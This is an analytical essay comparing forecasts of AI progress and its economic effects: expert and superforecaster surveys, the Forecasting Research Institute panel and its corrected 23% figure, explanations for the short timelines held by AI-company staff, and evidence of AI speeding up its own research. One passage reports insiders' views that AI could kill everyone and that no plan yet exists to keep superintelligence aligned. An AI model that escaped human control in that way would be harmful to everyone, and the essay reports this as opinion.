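There are also reasons to be cautious about the economists' answers. The researchers invited 4,866 experts of all kinds, and the final sample contained 121. Experts earned $100 an hour for a survey that took eight hours on average, and the people willing to do that may not be typical. The institute's summary calls the economists "leading", but only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names, and 63% had never published in one of the discipline's five top journals. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference.

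### Is the argument about AI or about economics?

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how good AI will get, and otherwise reason in much the same way. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how much they differ.

One can simulate a growth forecast by drawing a scenario at random using the respondents' probabilities, then a forecaster, then a growth rate from the range that forecaster considers plausible in that scenario. The results vary partly because each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen and how fast the economy would grow in it. They also vary because forecasters disagree about capability (how likely rapid progress is) and about economics (how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario).

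Individual uncertainty accounted for about 84% of the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030, disagreement about economics for 16%, and disagreement about AI capability for only 0.3%. The pattern was similar in every group, and for forecasts of wealth inequality, unemployment and the size of the labour force. The AI experts were especially divided about the size of the labour force in 2050, and disagreement about economics accounted for 62% of the variance in those forecasts.

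Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong, but their result depends on the economists' shared view that rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. The variance due to disagreement about capability is the variance in people's probabilities of rapid progress multiplied by the square of its effect on growth. If the economists had expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same disagreement about capability would have produced a hundred times as much variance, easily more than their disagreement about economics did.

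In the researchers' example, one invented forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. They nearly agree about growth if progress is slower. Disagreement about capability contributes 11% of the variance in this example, and disagreement about economics contributes about 3%.

So Cunningham could be right about people who expect rapid AI to transform growth, and Karger and colleagues about people who don't. Some famous disagreements between economists do seem to fit Cunningham's account. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, with Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI that firms could realistically adopt in the near term, and projects that it will raise American productivity by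 0.71% in total over ten years. Korinek modelled an economy that already has AGI, and his scenarios reach growth of 18% a year. They could accept most of each other's reasoning and still arrive at these different figures.

The researchers also acknowledge that two economists who both assume rapid progress may be imagining very different machines, because the rapid scenario combines excellent software with excellent robots and has no upper limit. If so, some of the apparent disagreement about economics is really about AI.

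### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys the same 339 experts, about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public over three years. The industry experts' forecasts differed little from everyone else's, but only 20 of the 76 industry experts who completed the first three rounds worked at leading companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia).

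Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts to disagreement among experts, a larger share than Karger and colleagues found for most of their questions. In February 2026 the panel answered a shorter version of Karger and colleagues' survey. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Rapid scenario by 2030 | US growth in 2030 if rapid | US growth in 2050 if rapid |
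|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 20% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | 15% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| Superforecasters | 15% | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| Public | 20% | 3.8% | 5.0% |

The panel's economists thought rapid progress twice as likely as the economists in the other study did, but their growth forecasts were hardly different. The panel's members may be more interested in AI, or opinion may have shifted over the winter. The computer scientists were among the least likely to expect rapid progress, yet they forecast the most growth from it by 2030. Knowing how the technology works doesn't seem to make people expect it sooner, at least in this sample, but it may lead them to predict larger effects once it arrives.

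The superforecasters look cautious as a group, but one of them predicted that the American economy would grow 32% a year between 2030 and 2050, with only a 10% chance of growth below 11%.

In the panel's round of April and May 2026, superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If it does arrive by then, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The panel also forecast when AI would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2037.

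The superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts or the public did. The panel uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average estimate of AI's level by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. By the spring, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be as important as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would be more important.

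### What the 23% measures

In the panel's first rounds in 2025, its experts forecast what percentage of panel members would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the state of AI. The panel's best-known result, 23% for rapid progress, is therefore strictly a predicted share of panel members, not the probability of rapid progress by 2030.

That November, critics objected that the question offered only three options. Someone who expected AI to stall at its 2025 level had to pick the slow scenario, even though it describes AI doing half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The critics also said that calling this scenario the slowest possibility may have encouraged people to think of considerable progress as the minimum.

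The other objection was that a share of votes isn't a probability. Suppose one expert is certain that AI will have mixed results in 2030 and that 23% of the panel will call it "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will be so powerful that everyone calls it "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both can answer 23%, but only the second sees any chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". One survey participant admitted to misdescribing the question after taking part.

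One of the study's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended most of the design. "Best match" was meant to cover outcomes slower than the slow scenario and faster than the rapid one, and respondents were told that progress might be uneven. Asking about the panel's future verdict also lets the institute score and reward good forecasts of an outcome that has no official measure. The author added that the question wasn't designed to capture extreme possibilities and that other survey questions did this better.

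The Forecasting Research Institute accepted that it had misreported the result and changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's public announcement, after the blogger titotal raised the error with the institute. Titotal later published a full account of the error.

The correction matters because people quote the 23% as the chance of AGI by 2030, a reading the panel's later answers don't support. In the spring of 2026, the experts gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive by 2039 if it arrived this century. Allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, the chance of AGI by 2039 is about one in five, and that date is nine years after the one in the scenario question. The second objection applies less to Karger and colleagues' survey, because its respondents gave probabilities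 that had to add up to 100%. The first applies fully, because the survey used the same three scenarios.

### Metaculus and Samotsvety

Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them, has two long-running questions about AGI. In the "weak" version, a single system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a test of common-sense language understanding and the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn to play the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The "strong" version requires passing a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine, scoring high on academic and programming tests, and being able to assemble a detailed model car from its instructions.

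Forecasts used to put such events about 50 years away. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 this had fallen to about five years, even for the version that includes robotics. That points to around 2030, roughly two decades before the expert panel's date. Much of the gap must come from the definitions. The panel's definition requires a system to outperform nine in ten professionals in every desk job, and a system could build the model car and pass every exam without doing that. The panel's date also depends on most of its members agreeing.

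In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with excellent results in forecasting tournaments, gave about a 30% chance that AGI would arrive by 2030. It defined AGI as a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% of ability who can consult experts. The forecast is nearly four years old, so it is a poor guide to what the members think today, but it shows that some skilled forecasters outside the companies took early AGI seriously before most people had used a chatbot. One of them, Eli Lifland, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so Samotsvety's forecast and the AI Futures Project's are not entirely independent.

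## Do builders expect more because of what they know, who they are or what they gain?

Samotsvety's forecast shows that people can take early AGI seriously without building models. But Anthropic's staff expect far more from AI by 2030 than the public does, and the frontier company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed saw fewer obstacles than academics did. One explanation is that builders use the strongest models all day and see new ones early. Another is that people who already expect a lot from AI are the ones who go to work on it. Builders also have an interest in rapid progress, because their shares, salaries and status depend on it. Finally, someone whose colleagues discuss superintelligence over lunch may come to find the idea normal.

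This question predates most frontier companies. AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* suggests that AGI researchers may be close enough to the work to see what is coming before that knowledge reaches other AI researchers and then the public. It also suggests selection, since people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it. A third possible explanation is the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take, which could shorten forecasts even without financial incentives or influence from colleagues. One sign of it would be staff at each company expecting their own employer to reach AGI well before its rivals.

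### What each explanation predicts

All of these explanations could be partly true. They differ in what they imply about people who share only some of the builders' circumstances, such as former staff, who have the experience but no longer the salary. The table shows what you would expect to find if each explanation were the only true one.

| | Information | Selection | Interest | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
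| Former staff | Keep short timelines until their knowledge is out of date | Keep short timelines | Lengthen them after selling their shares | Drift towards their new colleagues' views |
| Heavy users outside the companies | Come close to staff | Come close only if enthusiasm led them to use AI | Resemble other outsiders | Resemble other outsiders |
| New recruits in their first week | Resemble outsiders with similar skills | Already resemble staff | Resemble staff once they have a stake | Resemble outsiders, then converge over months |
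| Staff without shares | Resemble other staff | Resemble other staff | Expect less than other staff | Resemble other staff |
| Gap between staff and public | Covers present AI as well as future AI | Mostly about future AI | Widest where optimism helps the company | Mostly about future AI, which nobody can check yet |

For these rows, surveys cover heavy users and judgements of present AI fairly well, but the evidence on former staff is mostly anecdotal. Nobody appears to have published timelines broken down by how long staff have worked at a frontier company or by whether they own shares.

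### How strong would selection have to be?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a programme on the future of AI at Cambridge University, thinks the gap may simply reflect people's attitudes when they choose a career. He says in *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'* (Barfield, 2025) that someone very optimistic about present techniques is more likely to join a company putting a lot of resources into them.

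Suppose the whole gap comes from who joins, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. In the polls by Sacher and colleagues, 39% of adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. A town of 10,000 people with the public's views would have 3,900 believers and 6,100 doubters. A company that hired 91 of the believers and nine of the doubters would have taken one believer in 43 and one doubter in 678. Believers would therefore have to be about 16 times as likely as doubters to end up on the staff.

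Several smaller preferences could multiply to produce a factor as large as sixteen. The combined factor would be 15.6 if believers were 2.5 times as likely as others to apply, 2.5 times as likely as other applicants to get an offer and accept it, and 2.5 times as likely as other recruits to stay until the poll.

The general public is also the wrong starting point, because the people who might realistically apply to Anthropic mostly have degrees and office skills and already use AI a good deal. They were probably more optimistic than average to begin with. Their answers to the Nobel question are unknown, so the table covers several possibilities.

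| Share of the pool who hold the belief | Odds in the pool | How many times as likely believers must be to join |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (all adults) | 0.64 | 16 |
| 55% | 1.2 | 8 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 4 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 2.5 |

If four-fifths of the pool already held the belief, a fairly mild preference would be enough. However, the answers to another question from the same polls are harder to explain this way. Among Americans who regularly use AI at work, 56% expected it to match professionals on at least seven of the eight tasks by 2030, compared with 96% of staff. If regular users were the pool, believers would have to be 19 times as likely to join as non-believers. Some regular users may use AI only lightly, so the real pool may be more optimistic. But about 90% of the pool would have to hold the belief already for believers to need to be only 2.5 times as likely to join.

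The staff figures may be too high. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so the 1,334 who answered in August were probably a minority, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer. If only 80% of all staff expected a Nobel-level discovery, the factor of 16 would fall to about six.

There is good evidence that selection was strong in Anthropic's early years. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members had come to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. They probably took powerful AI seriously long before they joined Anthropic.

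Selection can also produce early dates among people who don't work at an AI company. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* analyses published predictions and finds that futurists were slightly more optimistic than even the people working on AGI. Futurists had no unreleased models to look at, but their profession attracts people who expect the future to be dramatic.

Selection is a less convincing explanation for the whole company today. A start-up with a few dozen people can hire mostly believers, but a company with thousands also needs accountants, recruiters and lawyers, and the August poll covered every department. Either Anthropic still attracts believers for nearly every kind of job, or many people change their minds after they join.

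### What the staff can see

Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers and often try models before their release, according to IT之家. In an earlier Anthropic survey, the company's engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Coding agents came later, and TecnoAndroid reports that engineers' code output tripled within a month of the agents' arrival and that the sales, legal and recruiting teams also became more productive. Even a recruiter who knows nothing about how models are trained may therefore have seen her own job change quickly.

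TecnoAndroid makes the good point that if privileged access explained the gap, staff and the public should also disagree about what AI can do today, but they hardly disagree on the hardest tasks. This is strong evidence against the idea that staff know of a hidden ability. An employee who had seen an unreleased model carry out a whole scientific study would presumably have said that AI could do it, unless she thought the question was about products already on sale.

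The objection is weaker if the staff's extra knowledge is about how fast AI improves. Staff and outsiders could agree about what AI can do now but disagree about its rate of improvement if only the staff have followed it for long. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* interprets the survey's results as reflecting the two groups' different experiences of AI's capabilities. But the record of past models is public, so an outsider could learn much the same from old test results. The staff's advantage may be mostly that they have felt the change in their own work, which makes it more vivid but doesn't make their extrapolations more accurate.

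Heavy users outside the company expect more than non-users but much less than staff, which partly supports this explanation. The New Indian Express reports that Claude users in occupations highly exposed to AI expected about the same increase in its abilities over the following year as those in less exposed ones. If watching AI take over their tasks raised people's expectations, you would expect the two groups to differ. But everyone in that survey already used Claude, so even those in less exposed jobs had seen a good model at work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) asks whether people's use of AI shapes their expectations, but a single round of answers can't show whether the use or the expectations came first.

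Some of the gap comes from differences in people's jobs rather than in their beliefs about AI. People in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to be able to take over the least of their work, and these jobs are far more common in the American workforce than at Anthropic. A plumber and a programmer could agree entirely about AI and still give very different answers about their own jobs. But this explains little of the gap, since even Americans in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do less than half as large a share of their work as Anthropic's staff expected for theirs.

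If the staff do have better information, outsiders should come to agree with them after a delay. The public's answer to the Nobel question rose by five points between August and late September, raising the odds from 0.64 to 0.79. If the odds kept growing at that rate, the public would reach the staff's 91% about fifteen months after the first poll. That is close to Peter McCrory's estimate that Anthropic is a year and a half ahead in adopting AI. Two polls are very weak evidence of a trend, so the match may well be a coincidence. Advertising by AI companies could also move the public in the same direction.

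### What they stand to gain

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that AI companies need their big investments to pay off. He thinks their warnings serve the same purpose as their promises, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to operate is also telling everyone to depend on it.

Truthdig puts Anthropic's commitments over the next decade at roughly $1 trillion, which it can't cancel. It also cites a Financial Times calculation that the company would need $600 billion in annual revenue to give investors a 20% return, compared with the roughly $470 billion that Alphabet, Google's parent company, now takes in. A company in that position needs the economy to change soon and needs investors to believe that it will. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues in 2025 that the AI companies have to raise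 another $20 billion every year, and that the key to this is managing investors' expectations.

This is a strong reason to distrust what companies choose to publicise, but it explains their employees' private beliefs much less well. One employee's answer to a poll doesn't affect the share price, and employees who own shares have a reason to want an accurate forecast so they can decide when to sell. According to Nolan, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and closer to $1 trillion within ten days, so a mistake about its prospects could be expensive.

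Some employees' public statements are also poor advertising. In September, shortly after resigning from Anthropic, Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human aims, according to Davis in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*. Kersting's sales pitch works only if the company presents itself as the one that can control the danger, and Hubinger said something close to the opposite two months before its shares went on sale. It would be hard to hold his view while thinking very powerful AI was fifty years away, although danger and timing are separate questions.

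Such candour is good evidence of sincerity, but people can sincerely believe something that suits them. Someone who has given up a secure job for shares in an AI company will find it unpleasant to conclude that AI is overrated, and may stop looking for reasons to think it is.

Former staff are a better test, because beliefs produced by pay should weaken once the pay stops. Many of those who leave keep their short timelines. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI long ago and still expects AI to take over AI research within a few years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. People who considered the technology a bubble would be unlikely to think this.

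That reply is limited because some former employees probably still own shares, and others have built new careers around warning people about AI. The best-known leavers are also unrepresentative, because an engineer who quits after deciding that AGI is far off has no reason to tell the newspapers. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI, told an interviewer in 2025 that AGI was about ten years away, and the four former company researchers in Field and colleagues' study were divided. Even when leavers do keep short timelines, that doesn't show that they learned anything at work, because people who expected AGI soon before they joined would probably still expect it after they left.

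The older surveys are stronger evidence that the gap doesn't depend on a financial motive. People at AGI conferences in 2012 expected human-level AI ten years sooner than the most-cited AI researchers did, when the subject offered little money or prestige. Financial interest can't have created the gap, though it may have widened it since then.

### The influence of colleagues

Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews generally said their coworkers thought much as they did. Everyone from a frontier company reported regular discussions at work about AI improving itself. This is consistent with workplaces shaping opinions, but equally consistent with selection, because people tend to choose employers they agree with.

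Comparing companies would help, because if culture matters, staff timelines should differ between companies with equally good models. There are hints of this. Yann LeCun remained a sceptic while running research at Meta, and the Chinese professor in the interviews described companies in China as more interested in useful products than in AGI. But a few people's views can't establish how whole companies differ, and the detailed staff figures come only from Anthropic.

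### Sceptics have careers too

All of these explanations apply equally to people who expect AGI late or never. A professor who has said for ten years that language models are a dead end would lose standing if they turned out not to be. LeCun now runs a start-up, and would presumably find it easier to raise money if investors doubted his rivals' approach. Narayanan and Kapoor are best known for arguing that AI is a normal technology. The academics interviewed also described a university culture that rewards doubt. Research grants, however, can give academics a reason to predict rapid change, since a government that thinks AI is about to change everything is likely to spend more on studying it.

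Selection affects universities as well, because the people who leave them for AI companies are not a random sample. Suppose 100 students are finishing doctorates in machine learning, and half of them expect AGI soon. Thirty of the believers and ten of the doubters join frontier companies, and the rest stay in academia. Believers now make up 75% of the company group and 33% of the academic group, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind. Most people in each group now have colleagues who mostly agree with them, which may make them more confident than they were as students.

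Sceptics usually have less money at stake than someone with a large holding of Anthropic shares. That is a reason to discount their views somewhat less for financial interest, but it doesn't change the effects of selection or colleagues. Sceptics also remember a long history of failed predictions about AI, which is information that newer builders may lack.

### How much should an outsider update?

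Suppose you think AGI has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and then learn that most builders expect it by then. How much you should change your estimate depends mainly on how likely builders would be to say this if AGI weren't coming by 2030.

If builders have good information, they might say "soon" 90% of the time when AGI is near and only 30% of the time when it isn't. If you thought there was a 30% chance that AGI is near, hearing them say "soon" should raise your estimate to 56%. If their views come entirely from selection, interest or culture, they might say "soon" 90% of the time whether or not AGI is near, and your estimate should stay at 30%.

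You don't know which of these is right, so your estimate should fall in between. If you think there is a two-in-three chance that the builders' views reflect good information, it should rise to about 44%, but if you think the chance is one in three, it should rise to only 36%. These inputs are invented, but they show how even a one-in-three chance that the builders would have said "soon" regardless can remove nearly half of the update. An outsider who already expected long timelines and hears that most professors agree should discount their testimony in the same way.

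If culture explains much of why builders expect more, 1,334 employees who work in the same place and read the same internal messages may provide only a handful of independent opinions. Views that go against a person's surroundings deserve more weight. Examples are LeCun's scepticism while he was at Meta and Yoshua Bengio's belief, after a career spent mainly in a university, that human-level AI could be close. But a company with thousands of employees will always have some dissenters, and journalists like to quote them.

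Outsiders can also trust some kinds of statement more than others. AI Impacts points out that selection biases forecasts only to the extent that they rest on personal judgement rather than an explicit method that others can check. If an engineer reports that last week an agent finished a job that used to take her team a month, her report is useful evidence whatever her reasons for joining the company. Her forecast of when AGI will arrive adds much less to that evidence than her confidence might suggest.

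This approach works only as long as outsiders can check some of what the builders report. Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep their best research systems to themselves. If companies do, insiders' testimony will become both more important and harder to verify. Outside evaluators such as METR can help because they see some of the internal evidence without working for the companies.

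### A study that would separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would come from asking the same people for forecasts before and after an AI company hires them. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a good model because Murphy and colleagues have surveyed its members repeatedly since June 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute has already repeated a question from the first round. Some members will no doubt change jobs, but only 20 of those who completed the early rounds worked at leading AI companies, so there will probably be too few moves into or out of those companies to provide this evidence.

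To test this, researchers could recruit about a thousand people who might join a frontier company, such as doctoral students and experienced engineers. The researchers would ask for their timelines before they applied for jobs, when they received an offer, during their first week and every few months after that, including after they sold shares or left. People who turned down offers would be the comparison group, because everyone's expectations may change as AI improves.

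If selection explains the gap, future recruits will already have shorter timelines in the first survey. If their timelines shorten when they receive shares and lengthen again after they sell them, that would point to financial interest. Information and culture are harder to separate, because a recruit gets new models and new colleagues on the same day. One solution would be to give randomly chosen outside researchers several months with unreleased models and a budget like that of Anthropic's staff, but no contact with the staff. If their timelines became as short as the staff's, access alone would be enough to explain the gap.

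The companies would have to cooperate with most of this. Anthropic already polls its employees, so it could easily start by publishing its next results broken down by how long employees have worked there.

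## Whose forecasts have come closest so far?

Since early 2025, people who expected rapid progress have been the most accurate about what AI would be able to do, especially in mathematics. Their forecasts of when AI would match general human ability have been much less accurate. The economy has so far behaved roughly as economists predicted.

### Eighteen months of forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by 24 October 2026. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and both underestimated progress. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, what a company leader expected in six months took six to 18 months.

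Benjamin Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, so this result favors his view. But he also scores his own forecasts, and most of his errors were in the same direction as everyone else's. He joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he hadn't expected until about 2030.

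Part of Todd's mistake was arithmetical. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) put the best score at about 25%, up from 10% at the start of that year. A straight line through those two points reaches 49% by the end of 2026. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that steady progress multiplies a low score, so that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. One way to allow for this is to track the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which had tripled in nine months, from 1:9 to 1:3. If it had kept tripling every nine months, the score would be about 66% by the end of 2026. Models easily passed 66% with months to spare, so progress on the test must also have sped up.

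Most forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would become able to do longer tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, but models reached that level in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which looked about right in October.

Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to have annualised revenue (the current rate multiplied up to a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which its critics treated as wild, was too low on revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Overall, though, Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. Revenue is the one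 subject on which he may have been too optimistic, since he forecast $225 billion for the frontier companies by the end of the year.

The worst forecasts were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI wouldn't solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" when he made it in July 2025.

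Forecasters even underestimated how good AI would become at forecasting. Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged that they were close. Two weeks after that, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

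The ranking of superforecasters, experts and the public is fairly solid, because the panel asked all three the same questions. Company leaders are harder to rank because they make their forecasts mostly in interviews and essays, so anyone scoring them has to decide which remarks count. The misses are also closer to one large surprise than to half a dozen separate ones, which limits how much credit the optimists should get. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and people who assumed it wouldn't were then wrong about mathematics, coding and revenue all at once.

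### What company leaders said would happen

Elon Musk, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman have all made predictions with dates attached. The table includes one from Anthropic as a company.

| Prediction | Made | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | End of 2020 | Failed |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | March 2024 | End of 2025 | Failed |
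| Altman: AI agents join the workforce and change what companies produce | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Late |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | March 2025 | September 2025 | Late |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" | March 2025 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Altman: AI that can work out new insights | June 2025 | End of 2026 | Came true in mathematics |
| Altman: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | On time, by OpenAI's account |

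Todd's description of leaders as slightly too optimistic doesn't fit Musk. Tripling the time Musk allowed for robotaxis, as the rule of thumb suggests, moves the deadline to spring 2024, when Tesla had no robotaxis in public service. In January 2026, Musk gave a new date for AI smarter than any human, the end of that year or 2027.

Amodei correctly forecast that AI would soon write most of the code at companies like his, but his date was too early by most of a year or more. At Google, AI's share of new code was 25% in 2024, 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% by April 2026, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). When the forecast fell due in autumn 2025, then, even a leading AI company was only about halfway there, and ordinary employers were presumably further behind. Amodei said that October that the forecast had already come true inside Anthropic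 and at some other companies, but the figure Anthropic later published for its own merged code was "more than 80%", and that was for May 2026.

Altman's forecast is harder to prove wrong because he hedged it, saying that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Coding agents did arrive that year, but it's difficult to find a company outside the software industry whose output they visibly changed before 2026.

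His goal of a research intern is a firmer commitment. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met the goal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company meant a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents working alone succeeded at 35% of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours. One could perhaps argue that a system with that success rate still counts as an intern, but OpenAI both set the goal and decided that it had met it.

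### An older record of missed dates

AI researchers were making overoptimistic forecasts long before Musk. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The chess prediction took until 1997 to come true. In 1996 a program settled a question in algebra that had been open for decades, but anything a non-mathematician would call important took much longer. Simon also wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

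Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts disagreed considerably, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that AI was 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five well-known cases, including the plans for the Dartmouth workshop, Dreyfus's criticism of the field and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecasts. They found experts generally overconfident and argued that explicit models do better than expert judgement.

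It isn't surprising that experts are bad at forecasting AGI, since it has never happened. MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, contrasts them with astronomers, who can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they have thousands of past eclipses to learn from.

People usually cite this history against short timelines, but it also counts against confident long ones. If experts' dates carry little information, a professor's forecast of 2070 deserves no more trust than an engineer's forecast of 2029. Someone who predicts "twenty years" has usually retired or changed subjects by the time anyone can check. Many builders now give dates within five years, so they will still be around to explain their forecasts when those dates arrive.

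### Is AI speeding up its own research?

Short timelines increasingly depend on AI accelerating AI research, so a good record of forecasting that acceleration would be most useful. Measurements of it come mainly from the AI companies, and the results conflict.

The strongest evidence of acceleration is METR's November study of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on an index that combines many tests. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which is consistent with the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 times for AI's contribution alone. METR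 warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real gain, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Its researchers didn't fully agree on the result.

Hardly anyone had forecast a speed-up that large. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who takes the possibility of runaway progress very seriously, had expected AI to make research only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic was also fairly cautious, saying in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026), which is compatible with 1.7.

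Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures, saying in informal polls in October that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research had already doubted an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. Still, individuals can gain a lot while the company gains modestly. If AI makes half the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast. In a response reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

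Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion in October, finding no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. According to the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Google surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and also tracked its models on 92 tests. The resulting index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before. AI was writing more than three-quarters of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person's involvement.

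Google's index was rising 30% faster than before, but this counted as "no significant acceleration" because the data were too noisy to rule out chance. The low end of METR's range for Anthropic was 1.3 times. So the two companies may be closer than the headlines suggested, although Anthropic does seem to be ahead.

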